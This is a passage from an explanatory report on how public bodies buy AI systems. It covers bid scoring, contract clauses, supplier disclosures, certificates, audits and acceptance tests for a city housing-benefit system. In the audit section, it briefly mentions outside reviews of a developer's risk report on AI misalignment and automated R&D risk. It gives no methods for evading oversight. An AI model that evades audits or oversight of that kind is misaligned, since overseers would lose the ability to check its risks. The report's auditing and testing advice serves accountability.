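IEEE 3119 is a standard for the procurement process (IEEE, 2025). It is 177 pages long and costs about €167. IEEE's *Why Guidelines and Regulatory Compliance are Needed in AI Procurement* describes it as suitable for public and private organisations and lists its six processes: problem definition, solicitation preparation, vendor evaluation, solution evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. Vendor and solution evaluation are separate because a reliable company can still offer an unsuitable product. The standard can help a city avoid skipping a step, but it does not specify how many wrong refusals the city should tolerate. The city's buying team would probably get the most from the standard by using it to organise the work and taking the contract text from the EU clauses.

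### Scoring the bids

Suppose the city awards up to 50 points for price, 35 for function and 15 for oversight, which includes the quality of the explanations. Two bids meet all the mandatory requirements.

| | Price (50) | Function (35) | Oversight (15) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid A | 50 | 30 | 3 | 83 |
| Bid B | 38 | 30 | 14 | 82 |

Bid A wins although its oversight is poor. A common formula gives the cheapest bid full marks for price and gives the others marks in inverse proportion to their price. If A costs €500,000, B's price score of 38 out of 50 means that it costs about €658,000 (50 × 500,000 / 658,000 ≈ 38). B would have won if it had been €18,000 cheaper, so a difference of less than 3% in B's price decides which system 400 applicants a day will face.

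The city can prevent this result by setting a minimum of 8 points for oversight, which excludes bid A, so B wins. Alternatively, it could move five points from price to oversight. If each bid keeps the same share of the available points, A gets 79 and B nearly 83. But an even cheaper bid with equally poor oversight could still win under the new weights, while a minimum would exclude it whatever its price.

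If every bidder scores below the minimum of 8, the city has no valid bid and must start again, so it should ask suppliers beforehand what they can offer. It has to publish the minimum together with the weights, since it can't add one after opening the bids.

A minimum score is only useful if the scale is well defined. Johnson and colleagues describe a city in which ten employees each gave every supplier between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as "Project plan", then met to compare scores and invited the three best suppliers for a live demonstration. Without a description of what earns 3 points or 14, such scores depend heavily on the scorer. The housing-benefit city could give up to five points each for how quickly caseworkers find the evidence, how easily they override a recommendation and how well the dashboard shows patterns. It would have to let caseworkers try each bidder's system before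 scoring oversight, because if only the three best bids on paper reach a demonstration, a supplier with a usable screen can lose its place to one with a well-written project plan.

The points awarded for price should also reflect the cost of supervising the system. If checking a recommendation takes one minute longer with A than with B, checking 400 applications a day takes 6.7 more hours, or slightly more than one caseworker's time. At €50,000 a year, an extra caseworker costs €200,000 over a four-year contract, which is more than the €158,000 the city would save by choosing A.

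### Updates, audits and trade secrets

In the EU model clauses, a "substantial modification" triggers updated documents, a new conformity assessment and the right to an extra audit. The term is about as narrow as in the AI Act, so an update that changes 35 of 500 recommendations might not qualify, and the supplier would be the first to decide whether it did. The city therefore needs its own, broader trigger, such as any change to the model, its instructions or its thresholds. The contract could require 30 days' notice, results for 500 closed files under both versions, the right to keep the old version for three months, and the old version's restoration within one working day if the new one fails. The minimum contract terms in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a set of proposals for AI in streets and other public spaces, also include a schedule of updates and their costs, and triggers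 for pausing or rolling back a system.

The contract should also keep new AI features off until the city agrees to them. City employees told Johnson and colleagues of suppliers that refused to let them opt out of AI features added to existing products. Six employees described struggling to disable such features in software that their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a city could hardly cancel a benefits system for the same reason.

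Article 20 of the model clauses gives the buyer fairly strong audit rights. The buyer or an independent auditor may inspect the supplier's information and premises and interview its staff once a year, or in connection with a substantial modification. The buyer can also publish the conclusions. It pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit reveals a breach. However, a buyer that audits in January and discovers a serious fault in March has no express right to a second audit that year. The article also does not mention companies that work for the supplier, such as the developer of the underlying model. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a clause that extends inspection to every supplier whose work is material to the system and to older versions of the documents. The clause also names the office that can pause the system, order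 corrections or end the contract, so that authority is clear in an emergency.

Suppliers may answer that their information is a trade secret, and contracts handle this very differently. The optional Article 14 gives an EU buyer access even to source code when it needs to explain a decision. By contrast, the June draft of the US General Services Administration's clause for federal contracts exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency issued the clause for new contracts around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had asked for (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

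The housing-benefit city needs error rates by group, known failures, the results of its own tests and the logs of its own cases. The contract can list these as information the supplier may never treat as confidential. The city rarely needs source code, and the contract can let an independent auditor see more sensitive material under a duty of secrecy. It is best to settle the list in the tender, because at that stage the city can still reject a bidder that refuses it.

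### Remedies and exit

The model clauses oblige a supplier to "immediately" correct a system that breaches them. If an audit finds a fault and the supplier does not repair it within a reasonable period set by the city, the supplier is in default. The clauses leave payment and liability to the main contract, so they do not specify the financial consequences of default. Termination alone is a weak threat when the city would have to decide 400 applications a day without the system, so smaller remedies are more credible. The city might hold back 30% of the first year's fee until the system passes its acceptance test, reduce the fee while a fault remains, and pay nothing while it has to suspend use for safety reasons.

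A fair procedure makes these remedies easier to use and more acceptable to bidders. Under the June draft of the US clause, if the contractor failed to correct a problem after specific written notice, and only then, it had to pay to remove the system. The agency also had to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding. The provision concerned the federal principles on unbiased AI, but the same steps would suit a failed override equally well.

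The contract should also settle who pays if an applicant sues. A procurement specialist in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted to know whether the supplier would cover the city in a lawsuit over bias. The EU model clauses require the supplier to cover claims over intellectual property, data protection "or equivalent rights". It is unclear whether this includes discrimination claims, so a city that wants them covered should name them in the contract.

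Exit terms are easiest to get before the supplier knows it will lose the customer. The model clauses give the buyer the logs when the contract ends and, as an option, the information it needs to manage the system's risks alone if it keeps using the system. If the housing-benefit contract ends in December 2030, applicants may still appeal in March 2031 against decisions made under it. The city therefore needs the logs, including the explanations caseworkers saw, in a format it can read without the supplier's software. It also needs the right to share the system's outputs. Officials at the federal disaster agency told GAO that they could not share a damage-assessment system's results with other federal and state bodies because they had not obtained the necessary data rights when the contract was awarded.

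### How purchases happen in practice

All these clauses assume that the buyer writes a tender and negotiates a contract. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI through other routes, such as purchasing cards and donations. They base this on interviews in mostly large cities between December 2023 and June 2024, not on a count of purchases, but it is consistent with how cheap AI tools have become. In one city, a department could spend up to a five-figure sum with little central oversight, and the IT leader often learned of a tool only after someone had bought it.

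Buyers who skip the tender usually accept the supplier's terms of use unchanged. Even negotiated contracts can be inadequate. One city that had trouble reaching its supplier discovered that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. Cities were starting to improve their documents during the study, often with templates from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US local governments. The coalition's vendor agreement requires suppliers to prepare for and remedy incidents and to let the government monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them.

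Federal agencies have more staff and money but similar problems. GAO-26-107859 covers 44 contracts and agreements behind the 13 purchases GAO reviewed. In some cases, the supplier introduced the AI rather than the agency. For example, the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and it came with a chatbot the agency had not specified. GAO notes that agencies can get new capabilities faster this way, but that without contract terms on AI, costs are more likely to rise and performance is more likely to deteriorate unnoticed.

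Pressure to move quickly explains some of these choices. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a contract under the normal federal rules can take two years to award. Officials at Maven, the programme that began without proper requirements, later balanced speed and care by giving several suppliers relatively small contracts and testing their products before committing to larger purchases. They also added performance requirements to later contracts. A city could run a similar test by paying two bidders to process 500 closed files each, with no effect on real applicants.

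Agencies have often failed to pass on what they learned. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired a system for detecting suicide risk in survey responses because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. Officials did not write down the lessons, although the department had other AI projects on suicide prevention. GAO recommended that four agencies systematically collect such lessons, including good contract clauses, and all four agreed.

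The housing-benefit city therefore needs both a good tender and a rule that covers every way AI can reach its caseworkers. It could forbid staff to use any AI tool on an application until someone has reviewed the tool, whatever it costs. When the city joins another government's contract, it could make its own clauses on logs, overrides and updates a condition of joining. A supplier may refuse, and the city would then have to decide whether the convenience of the shared contract is worth giving up those clauses. One city in Johnson and colleagues' study made such a rule practical by building the AI review into its online purchasing system.

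### Cost and small suppliers

Testable clauses cost both sides money. If checking the links in one file takes five minutes, the transparency test on 200 files takes about 17 hours. Having each of the eight caseworkers review 60 files, at 12 minutes per file, takes another 96 hours. Testing one supplier's system therefore uses more than two days of the whole office's casework time. The city can spare this much time for the winner but not for ten bidders, so it should use a shorter trial to compare bids.

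Under the EU model clauses, the supplier gets no extra fee for the work the clauses require unless the parties agree otherwise. Bidders will include that work in their prices, so the city can at least see it when comparing bids. How a supplier charges also matters. Army officials told GAO they had rejected a proposal to license targeting software for about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have totalled more than $500 million a year. The General Services Administration chose to pay for use instead of licences for its chatbot platform because it expected most employees to use it little. If the supplier of a benefits system charges for each file processed, the contract should include free test runs, or the city will have a financial reason to test less.

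Small suppliers probably suffer most from long lists of requirements. Suppose the documents, test runs and audit support cost any supplier €60,000. A company with 30 similar customers can reuse most of this work. A newcomer has to recover the whole sum from one contract, and if that raises its price from €500,000 to €560,000, it loses more than five of the 50 price points to a rival at €500,000. The newcomer may also depend on a large model developer that won't accept the city's terms. Crowell & Moring advise federal contractors to check whether their existing agreements with such developers allow them to pass on the duties in the US clause.

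The city can reduce this burden without giving up what it needs. It can ask all bidders for a short set of documents in a common format, request the full set only from finalists, and pay the finalists for their trials. It can also require less for less important uses. *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), from the industry group CGP, proposes this for the US clause. It divides AI into incidental, supporting and core uses and exempts the first two. Supporting uses would include workflows that "aid but do not drive" the results. A supplier could describe the housing-benefit system that way, since a caseworker makes every decision. The city should instead scale its requirements to how much a wrong output could harm an applicant. A tool that recommends refusing rent support would then need the full set of clauses, while one that drafts meeting notes would need only a few.

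## What can suppliers' documents and certificates prove?

Before a city awards a contract, most of what it knows about a system comes from documents that the supplier wrote or paid for. These documents can show what the supplier promises and which checks it has made. They are much weaker evidence that caseworkers can understand and correct the system's recommendations, because that also depends on the city's own files, staff and workload, which the people who wrote the documents have usually never seen.

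| Document | Who writes it | What the author examined | What it leaves open about users and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer of the underlying model | The model's intended uses and its results on general tests | How the model behaves inside the product |
| System card | The developer of the finished system | The model together with its safeguards | How the system performs on the buyer's task, with the buyer's staff |
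| Fact sheet | The supplier | Whatever it chooses to report in answer to set questions | Anything the supplier omits |
| Instructions for use | The supplier | Accuracy, limits and the oversight it considers necessary | Whether the buyer has enough people and time for that oversight |
| Impact assessment | Usually the buyer, sometimes the supplier | Likely effects on people, often before anyone uses the system | How many errors reviewers catch in practice |
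| EU declaration of conformity | The supplier | Its own product and files, measured against the AI Act | The evidence behind the declaration |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body that the supplier pays | The supplier's procedures for managing AI | Whether people can oversee a particular product |
| Third-party audit report | An outside auditor, often paid by the supplier | Whatever the two agreed to cover | Anything outside that scope |

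A document is evidence only for the version it describes, so the city should check that each one names the product and version in the bid. Model cards need particular care because the bidder often did not build the model and can't pass on facts the developer withheld. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports on a 2025 index that scored 13 model developers. Two of them, xAI and Midjourney, each scored 14 out of 100 and shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

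Article 27 of the AI Act lets a public body rely on an earlier impact assessment, including one by the supplier, if the cases are similar. A buyer with eight caseworkers could not rely on the oversight section of an assessment for a city with 20, because the cases would not be similar enough.

### What 39 suppliers disclosed

The best evidence on how suppliers fill in such documents comes from the AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a network of US local governments. The FactSheet has 23 open questions on a system's purpose, data, performance and governance. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of suppliers have used it. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

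They scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit. The rubric gives one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial disclosure and three for substantive disclosure. Two researchers independently scored each form on four subjects (use and its limits, governance, training data, and evaluation) and resolved their disagreements. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the study's co-authors, describes how the scale applies to intended use. A supplier that states an unhelpfully broad purpose gets one point. To get three, it has to name specific tasks and say which uses are inappropriate or untested.

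Suppliers did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark and ten got the middle one. One supplier wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Performance results were missing from 21 forms, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the suppliers that reported results had tested on publicly available data, so a buyer could not compare two products. Answers on governance were often sparse too, with blank fields, broken links and policies still "in progress".

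The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, not whether it was true. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, so a supplier could get full marks for figures that nobody has verified. The rubric was not designed for this form, and the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards which subject. The suppliers had also chosen to take part in a transparency scheme, so those outside it may well disclose less. None of the four subjects is specifically about whether a user can notice and correct an error, so a city that borrows the rubric should add that as a fifth.

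Schools can use a related rubric from the same organisation. *Opening the Book* (Quay-de la Vallee, Badurak and Thakur, 2025) sets out eight elements of transparency for educational software that uses AI.

### Why suppliers hold back

Kuehnert and colleagues attribute suppliers' thin answers partly to legal risk and competition, which are closely connected in public purchasing. Suppliers expect anything they write to a public body to become public. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that competitors can obtain it under freedom of information laws. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies worried most, since few have legal staff to advise them on what they can safely disclose.

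Suppliers that rent a language model from a developer often lack the information. Several interviewees wanted the form to offer standard answers for common models, because so many products use the same models.

The form also serves as an advertisement. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable register, and one supplier hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. When the form asked for performance results, another reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". That figure is relevant to a buyer, but it measures speed rather than oversight, since a caseworker could also save time by no longer opening the documents.

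Buyers are also partly responsible. One city finance specialist told the researchers that he or she did not want to get technical and cared only about how the product solved the problem. Bidders who suspect that nobody will read their technical answers have little reason to spend a week on them.

The city can remove some of these obstacles. It can tell bidders beforehand which answers the law allows it to keep confidential, and collect those in a separate annex. When a question is left blank, the city should ask whether the bidder is unwilling or unable to answer. A bidder that is unable can at least name the company that holds the information.

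### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that buyers should use the form to begin a dialogue and stop treating it as proof of quality. They think suppliers disclose more once they trust the buyer. A privacy specialist at one city described a supplier that answered as well as it could because it knew the exercise "wasn't a 'gotcha'". Its answers were imperfect, but they gave both sides something to work on. TechBetter accordingly advises public bodies to judge a form by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation.

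This is good advice on using a weak answer, because the buyer can at least see from a vague sentence what to ask next. The evidence that dialogue leads to better disclosure is weaker. It comes from interviews with participants, many of whom the researchers found through the coalition, and the study did not compare purchases with and without such a dialogue. Trust also takes time to build, while the buyer has the most leverage before it signs. A city that accepts incomplete answers in the hope of better ones later may find that the supplier has little reason to provide them.

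The city can have a short version of the dialogue before the award. Since it must treat bidders equally, it could send all of them the same follow-up questions with the same deadline, then ask each about the gaps in its own form. Important answers should go into the contract. Kuehnert and colleagues do not expect dialogue to be enough either, and want buyers to combine it with independent audits, pilots and tests. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone. They also suggest that governments share their experience with a product. Caseworkers in another city could explain in a half-hour phone call what they dislike about the override screen.

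### How to read "90% accuracy in internal testing"

One supplier in the study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and did not describe the test. If a bidder made this claim about the housing-benefit system, the city could ask:

| Follow-up question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What counted as correct? | If the system reads 90% of individual figures correctly and each application contains eight, it gets all eight right in only about 43% of applications, assuming the errors are independent |
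| How many cases did the test include? | If it was right on 45 of 50 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96% |
| Which cases did the supplier leave out? | If it dropped 15% of files as unreadable, the system was right on under 77% of all files |
| Where did the cases come from? | Another city may have different forms, rents and benefit rules |
| Who decided what the right answers were? | If the answers were old decisions, the test rewards the system for repeating an office's past mistakes |
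| What were the errors? | Ten unnecessary queries do much less harm than ten wrong refusals |
| Which version did the supplier test? | A later update may have changed the results |

The bidder should already have most of these answers, since it could not have calculated the 90% without them. If it can't say how many cases it tested, the city should disregard the figure. Good answers make the claim more credible but do not replace a test on the city's own files, because the bidder still chose which result to report.

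### How to read "mandatory human review"

Another supplier wrote that it dealt with algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". This could describe almost any arrangement, so a buyer would first need to find out who does the reviewing.

If the supplier's staff review the outputs, the city should ask how many they look at. At 400 applications a day and 20 working days a month, a monthly sample of 100 covers one application in 80, and the supplier would probably look at it after the decisions had taken effect. If the city's caseworkers are the reviewers, the supplier is describing work it expects the city to do, and the caseworkers have time to check only 240 of each day's 400 recommendations properly.

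The city should then ask what makes the review mandatory. The software might block a letter until a caseworker has opened the documents, or the requirement might only be a sentence in the manual. A required click on "confirm" would also fit the supplier's description. The city could also ask what reviewers see, whether they can change the outcome themselves, and how long the supplier assumed a review would take.

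The city can learn most by asking how many known errors reviewers caught in a test. A supplier that has never measured this does not know whether its review works. For bias, the city should also ask who compares results across groups of applicants.

### Why a certified process does not show that people can oversee a product

When documents contain little information about performance, public bodies often rely on certificates. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies use SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough sign that a supplier is well run, partly because no comparable certificates exist for a model's behaviour, its bias or its suitability for a particular office. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The report is good evidence about whether applicants' bank statements are safe, but it provides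 no evidence about whether the system reads them correctly.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, is closer to the subject. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI, not a piece of software. An outside body, not ISO, issues the certificate after checking that the procedures exist and that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

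A certified supplier must have a process for assessing risks, but it makes most of the resulting decisions itself. For example, its staff might record that caseworkers need ten minutes to fill in the form for overriding the system, discuss whether this could discourage them from disagreeing with it, and accept the risk because a redesign would delay the launch. An auditor could find no fault with the procedure even though the form would still take ten minutes.

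A supplier with a certified quality system can still sell an unsound product. In an extreme case from medical devices, the German certification body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. Over years of visits, it never had the implants themselves inspected or examined the company's business records. In 2010, French authorities discovered that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone. Few software suppliers commit such deliberate fraud, but optimism or haste can also lead a supplier with sound procedures to sell an unsound product.

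ISO/IEC 42001 certificates still have some value. A supplier without a procedure for handling complaints or recording changes will probably handle them badly, and a certificate saves the city from checking this itself. Three details determine how much it is worth:

- The scope, which might cover only one office or product line. If the supplier bought the housing-benefit software from another company last year, the certificate may not cover it.
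- The statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the standard's controls and justifies leaving any out. The city can ask for it along with the certificate.
- The accreditation of the certification body, which shows that somebody has checked the checker.

The city could therefore award a certificate a few points in the category for the supplier's organisation. It should award none for oversight, because otherwise a bidder could earn oversight points without showing anyone the system's screen.

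### Why most suppliers assess themselves

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines this as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the definition does not say who must carry it out. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including benefits, recruitment and credit, the supplier does so itself under a procedure called internal control. It has three steps:

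1. The supplier verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the product meets the requirements, including those on transparency and oversight.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the product, and plans to monitor it after sale, matches the documentation.

The supplier then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The Act defines this as a marking "by which a provider indicates" conformity, though people often take it for an official seal of approval. National authorities designate outside organisations, called notified bodies, to assess conformity, mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. Biometric systems are particularly likely to need a notified body when the supplier has not fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products such as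 medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require one.

According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers have little experience with AI and the risks differ from those of ordinary products. A shortage of qualified assessors could have delayed every product, and the fees would have hurt small suppliers most. The drawback is that a company decides whether its own oversight measures are effective, and it profits from a favourable result. Authorities can demand the documentation and impose fines, but normally only after the system is in use.

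US federal buyers have a similar problem. According to an article in Lawfare, the White House memorandum on buying language models, M-26-04, gives suppliers flexibility over what information they provide and lets them evaluate their own performance.

A declaration of conformity still has some value because it identifies who is responsible, and a supplier that signs a false one risks penalties. But a bidder that offers one in December 2026 is declaring compliance with rules that do not apply yet, and it has no harmonised standard on transparency or oversight to measure its product against. The city should ask for the evidence behind the declaration, above all the part of the technical documentation in which the supplier assesses the oversight measures the system needs. A single paragraph saying that a caseworker makes the final decision is little evidence of such an assessment.

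### Who the auditor is and what the auditor could see

An outside audit avoids the problem of self-assessment only if the auditor is independent and had access to the relevant evidence. Reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how much access can matter. In August 2026 the company published a report on the risks of its models, with some material removed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight".

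Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review or removed any part of the text. It did neither, and the reviewers disclosed that it had these rights. Reviewers had more protection in METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive internal data and could remove only non-public information. METR could reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether important findings depended on what was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

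Independence is harder to judge than access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic by the standards for accountants. The essay cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. These ties do not show that METR's conclusions were wrong, and METR did publish its doubts about the threshold, but readers can't tell whether a reviewer with friends at the company softened any of the wording.

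The city can ask the same things about an audit report on a benefits system, although such a system poses far smaller risks than the most advanced models. It should find out who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor does other business with the supplier, and whether the supplier could block publication. A supplier that can block publication could commission three audits and show the city only the best one, so the city should ask for a list of every audit in the past three years, including any that the supplier stopped early.

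The scope of the audit is equally important. An auditor can confirm the system's accuracy by running 1,000 files through it, without observing any caseworkers. To assess oversight, the auditor needs override logs and error reports from other customers, and a chance to watch users at work. The supplier may not hold the logs, in which case the auditor needs those customers' permission to get them. If the report does not mention users, the city should assume that the auditor did not study them.

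A city may have no claim against an auditor whose report turns out to be wrong. The auditor's contract is usually with the supplier, and it often limits compensation and who may rely on the findings. Courts have also been cautious about claims from people who did not hire the auditor. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the UK's House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on its accounts to buy shares. In a 2017 case arising from the breast implant scandal, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits unless there were signs that something was wrong. It left the conditions for compensation to national law.

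The city can ask the auditor for a reliance letter, a short agreement that allows the city to rely on the report and sets how much the auditor would pay for a negligent mistake. Auditors charge for taking on this risk, and some refuse. It is cheaper to have the supplier guarantee the audited figures in the contract, so that the city has a claim against the supplier if they are wrong.

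## How can buyers and auditors test the system before accepting it?

A buyer can learn more about transparency and oversight by watching its own staff use a system on its own files than by reading the supplier's documents. The table lists six tests for the housing-benefit system. The pass marks are examples, and each buyer has to set its own and publish them in the tender.

| Test | Input | Procedure | Pass mark | Typical failure | When |
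|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cases | 200 closed files the supplier has not seen | Compare recommendations with an answer key, and run 50 of the files repeatedly | 90% of recommended refusals are correct, and 45 of the 50 files get the same recommendation every time | A good average hides poor results for self-employed applicants | 50 files before award, all 200 at acceptance |
| Comprehension | Draft instructions and ten screens | Eight caseworkers answer questions and say what they would do next | Seven of the eight answer each essential question correctly | Staff read the confidence figure as the chance of fraud | Before award |
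| Override and stop | 80 recommendations to override, and 40 files in progress | Time each override, then stop the system without warning | Overriding takes at most 15 seconds longer than accepting, and nothing new comes out a minute after the stop | Letters already in the queue still go out | Short trial before award, full test at acceptance |
| Logs | Ten decisions from the override test | An auditor rebuilds each one from the log alone | Ten out of ten | The log gives the model version as "latest" | Acceptance |
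| Seeded errors | 30 files for each of 12 caseworkers, five of them with wrong recommendations | Staff decide at normal speed | Staff correct 54 of the 60 errors and reject at most 5% of right recommendations | Staff catch misread figures and miss misapplied rules | Acceptance |
| Pilot | 40 real applications a day for four weeks | A second caseworker decides every proposed refusal unaided before the letter goes out | The second caseworker disagrees with at most 5% of refusals, with no rise from the first week to the last | Checks get quicker and less careful | After the other five, before final acceptance |

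Running the tests in this order saves work, because wrong recommendations from the first test can be used as the seeded errors in the fifth. The full sequence costs too much to run on every bid, so the city should use the short versions of the tests to choose between two or three finalists. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB memorandum M-25-22, 2025) requires US federal agencies to test proposed systems before awarding a contract "to the greatest extent practicable".

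Testing can distinguish between systems whose bids look similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. With 400 applications a day, a gap of that size would mean 38 more files to check, more than one caseworker could check in a day.

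### The city's own cases

The first test needs an answer key. Some of the city's past decisions were wrong, so they can't serve as the key on their own. One senior caseworker could decide all 200 files afresh in about 67 hours. A second could then decide the files where the first disagrees with the original decision, perhaps 30 of them, in another ten hours. The second should not review only the files where the first disagrees with the system. That would correct the first caseworker's errors where the system was right but miss the files that both got wrong, which would inflate the system's score.

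A random sample will contain few difficult files, so the city should add more from self-employed applicants, people with foreign documents and tenants with handwritten agreements, and count each group separately. It should also replace names and account numbers before sending any file to a supplier.

Testers need to run each file more than once. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each group of four questions contained an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each. The study used only questions that at least one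 model had already got wrong, so its error rates can't be applied to payslips, but the drop shows that a single run can miss many errors.

If a model made random errors 3% of the time, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors tended to fall on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Caseworkers at the benefits office can learn to expect a mistake that the system always makes on weekly wages. But if the system makes the mistake only sometimes, two tenants with the same papers can get different recommendations, and nobody can tell staff in advance which files will be affected.

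To measure this, the city could make three variants of each of 50 files: one with the documents in a different order, one with a new scan of the payslip, and one with another applicant's name. It would then submit each original and its variants four times each, for 800 runs. The right recommendation is the same for all 16 runs of a file, so a simple program can check consistency without an answer key. The accuracy test is still needed because a system can be consistently wrong.

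The errors in the study also suggest which files to include. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the city has reason to include many poor scans. In 40% of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A caseworker who glances at the page could easily overlook a similar error, such as a rent of €940 read as €840. When the details of a familiar question had been changed, some models still answered the familiar version. The city could therefore include ordinary-looking applications with one unusual fact, such as a tenant who rents from a relative.

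### Testing the version on sale

A supplier may have tested its product through an API, which lets one program query another, while caseworkers will use a screen with its own instructions, filters and settings. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers using APIs judged about half of several AI models' answers to election questions inaccurate. Meta objected that the public uses a different product. A buyer can make the same objection to good results that a supplier obtained through an API.

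Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and repeated answers agreed more often. The ranking of the systems could also change, which matters to buyers comparing bids. Changing the API's instructions and settings to imitate the chat interface did not reliably close the gap. The researchers could not confirm that the API and chat interface used exactly the same model, so the cause is uncertain.

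The gap between API and web scores can go either way, so a buyer can't correct for it by taking three points off every API score. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to pseudo-science. On its scale, Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web, while GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 and 12.6. An API test may also miss some features entirely, since testers cannot reproduce some of ChatGPT's health features through the API (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026).

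Settings can matter as much as the route. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. When Kelly and colleagues reduced it from high to low for the model Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of question groups with 16 right answers fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. The share fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but barely changed on vision tasks. A benefits system set to low effort might therefore read payslips as well as before but make more mistakes applying the rules. High effort usually costs the supplier more, so a supplier has a reason to demonstrate the system at high effort and deliver it at a lower setting.

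The city should record the model version, effort setting, instructions and screen version for every test, and the contract should define that combination as the product the city accepted.

### Testing without access to the model

Few buyers will get to inspect a supplier's model, but they can test the system without doing so. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) gives US agencies two examples of how to do this. An agency can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier evaluation data and get the results back.

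Querying is the better option when the supplier can provide a working account. Caseworkers enter test files through the screen they will later use, and the city itself records every output, including error messages and delays. The main drawback is that the files usually pass through the supplier's servers.

Giving the supplier the data works even before anything is installed, but the supplier could then rerun bad files, correct outputs by hand or leave some out. M-25-22 allows supplier-run tests if the agency monitors them closely and, where practicable, gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce. The housing-benefit city could organise such a test in four steps:

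1. It sends 200 files in the morning, without the answers, and requires the results that afternoon.
2. A city employee watches the run and notes the configuration.
3. The supplier returns an output for every file, and the city counts unreadable files as failures.
4. The city later picks 20 of the files at random, runs them itself, and compares the results.

If more of the 20 outputs differ than the consistency test would lead the city to expect, it should reject the supplier's figures.

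Both methods also let a buyer investigate what influences the system. The city can change only the applicant's surname or postcode and see whether the recommendation changes, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did with religion in loan applications. This is especially useful when the supplier relies on another company's model and can't say what influences the system.

### Leaked files and staged demonstrations

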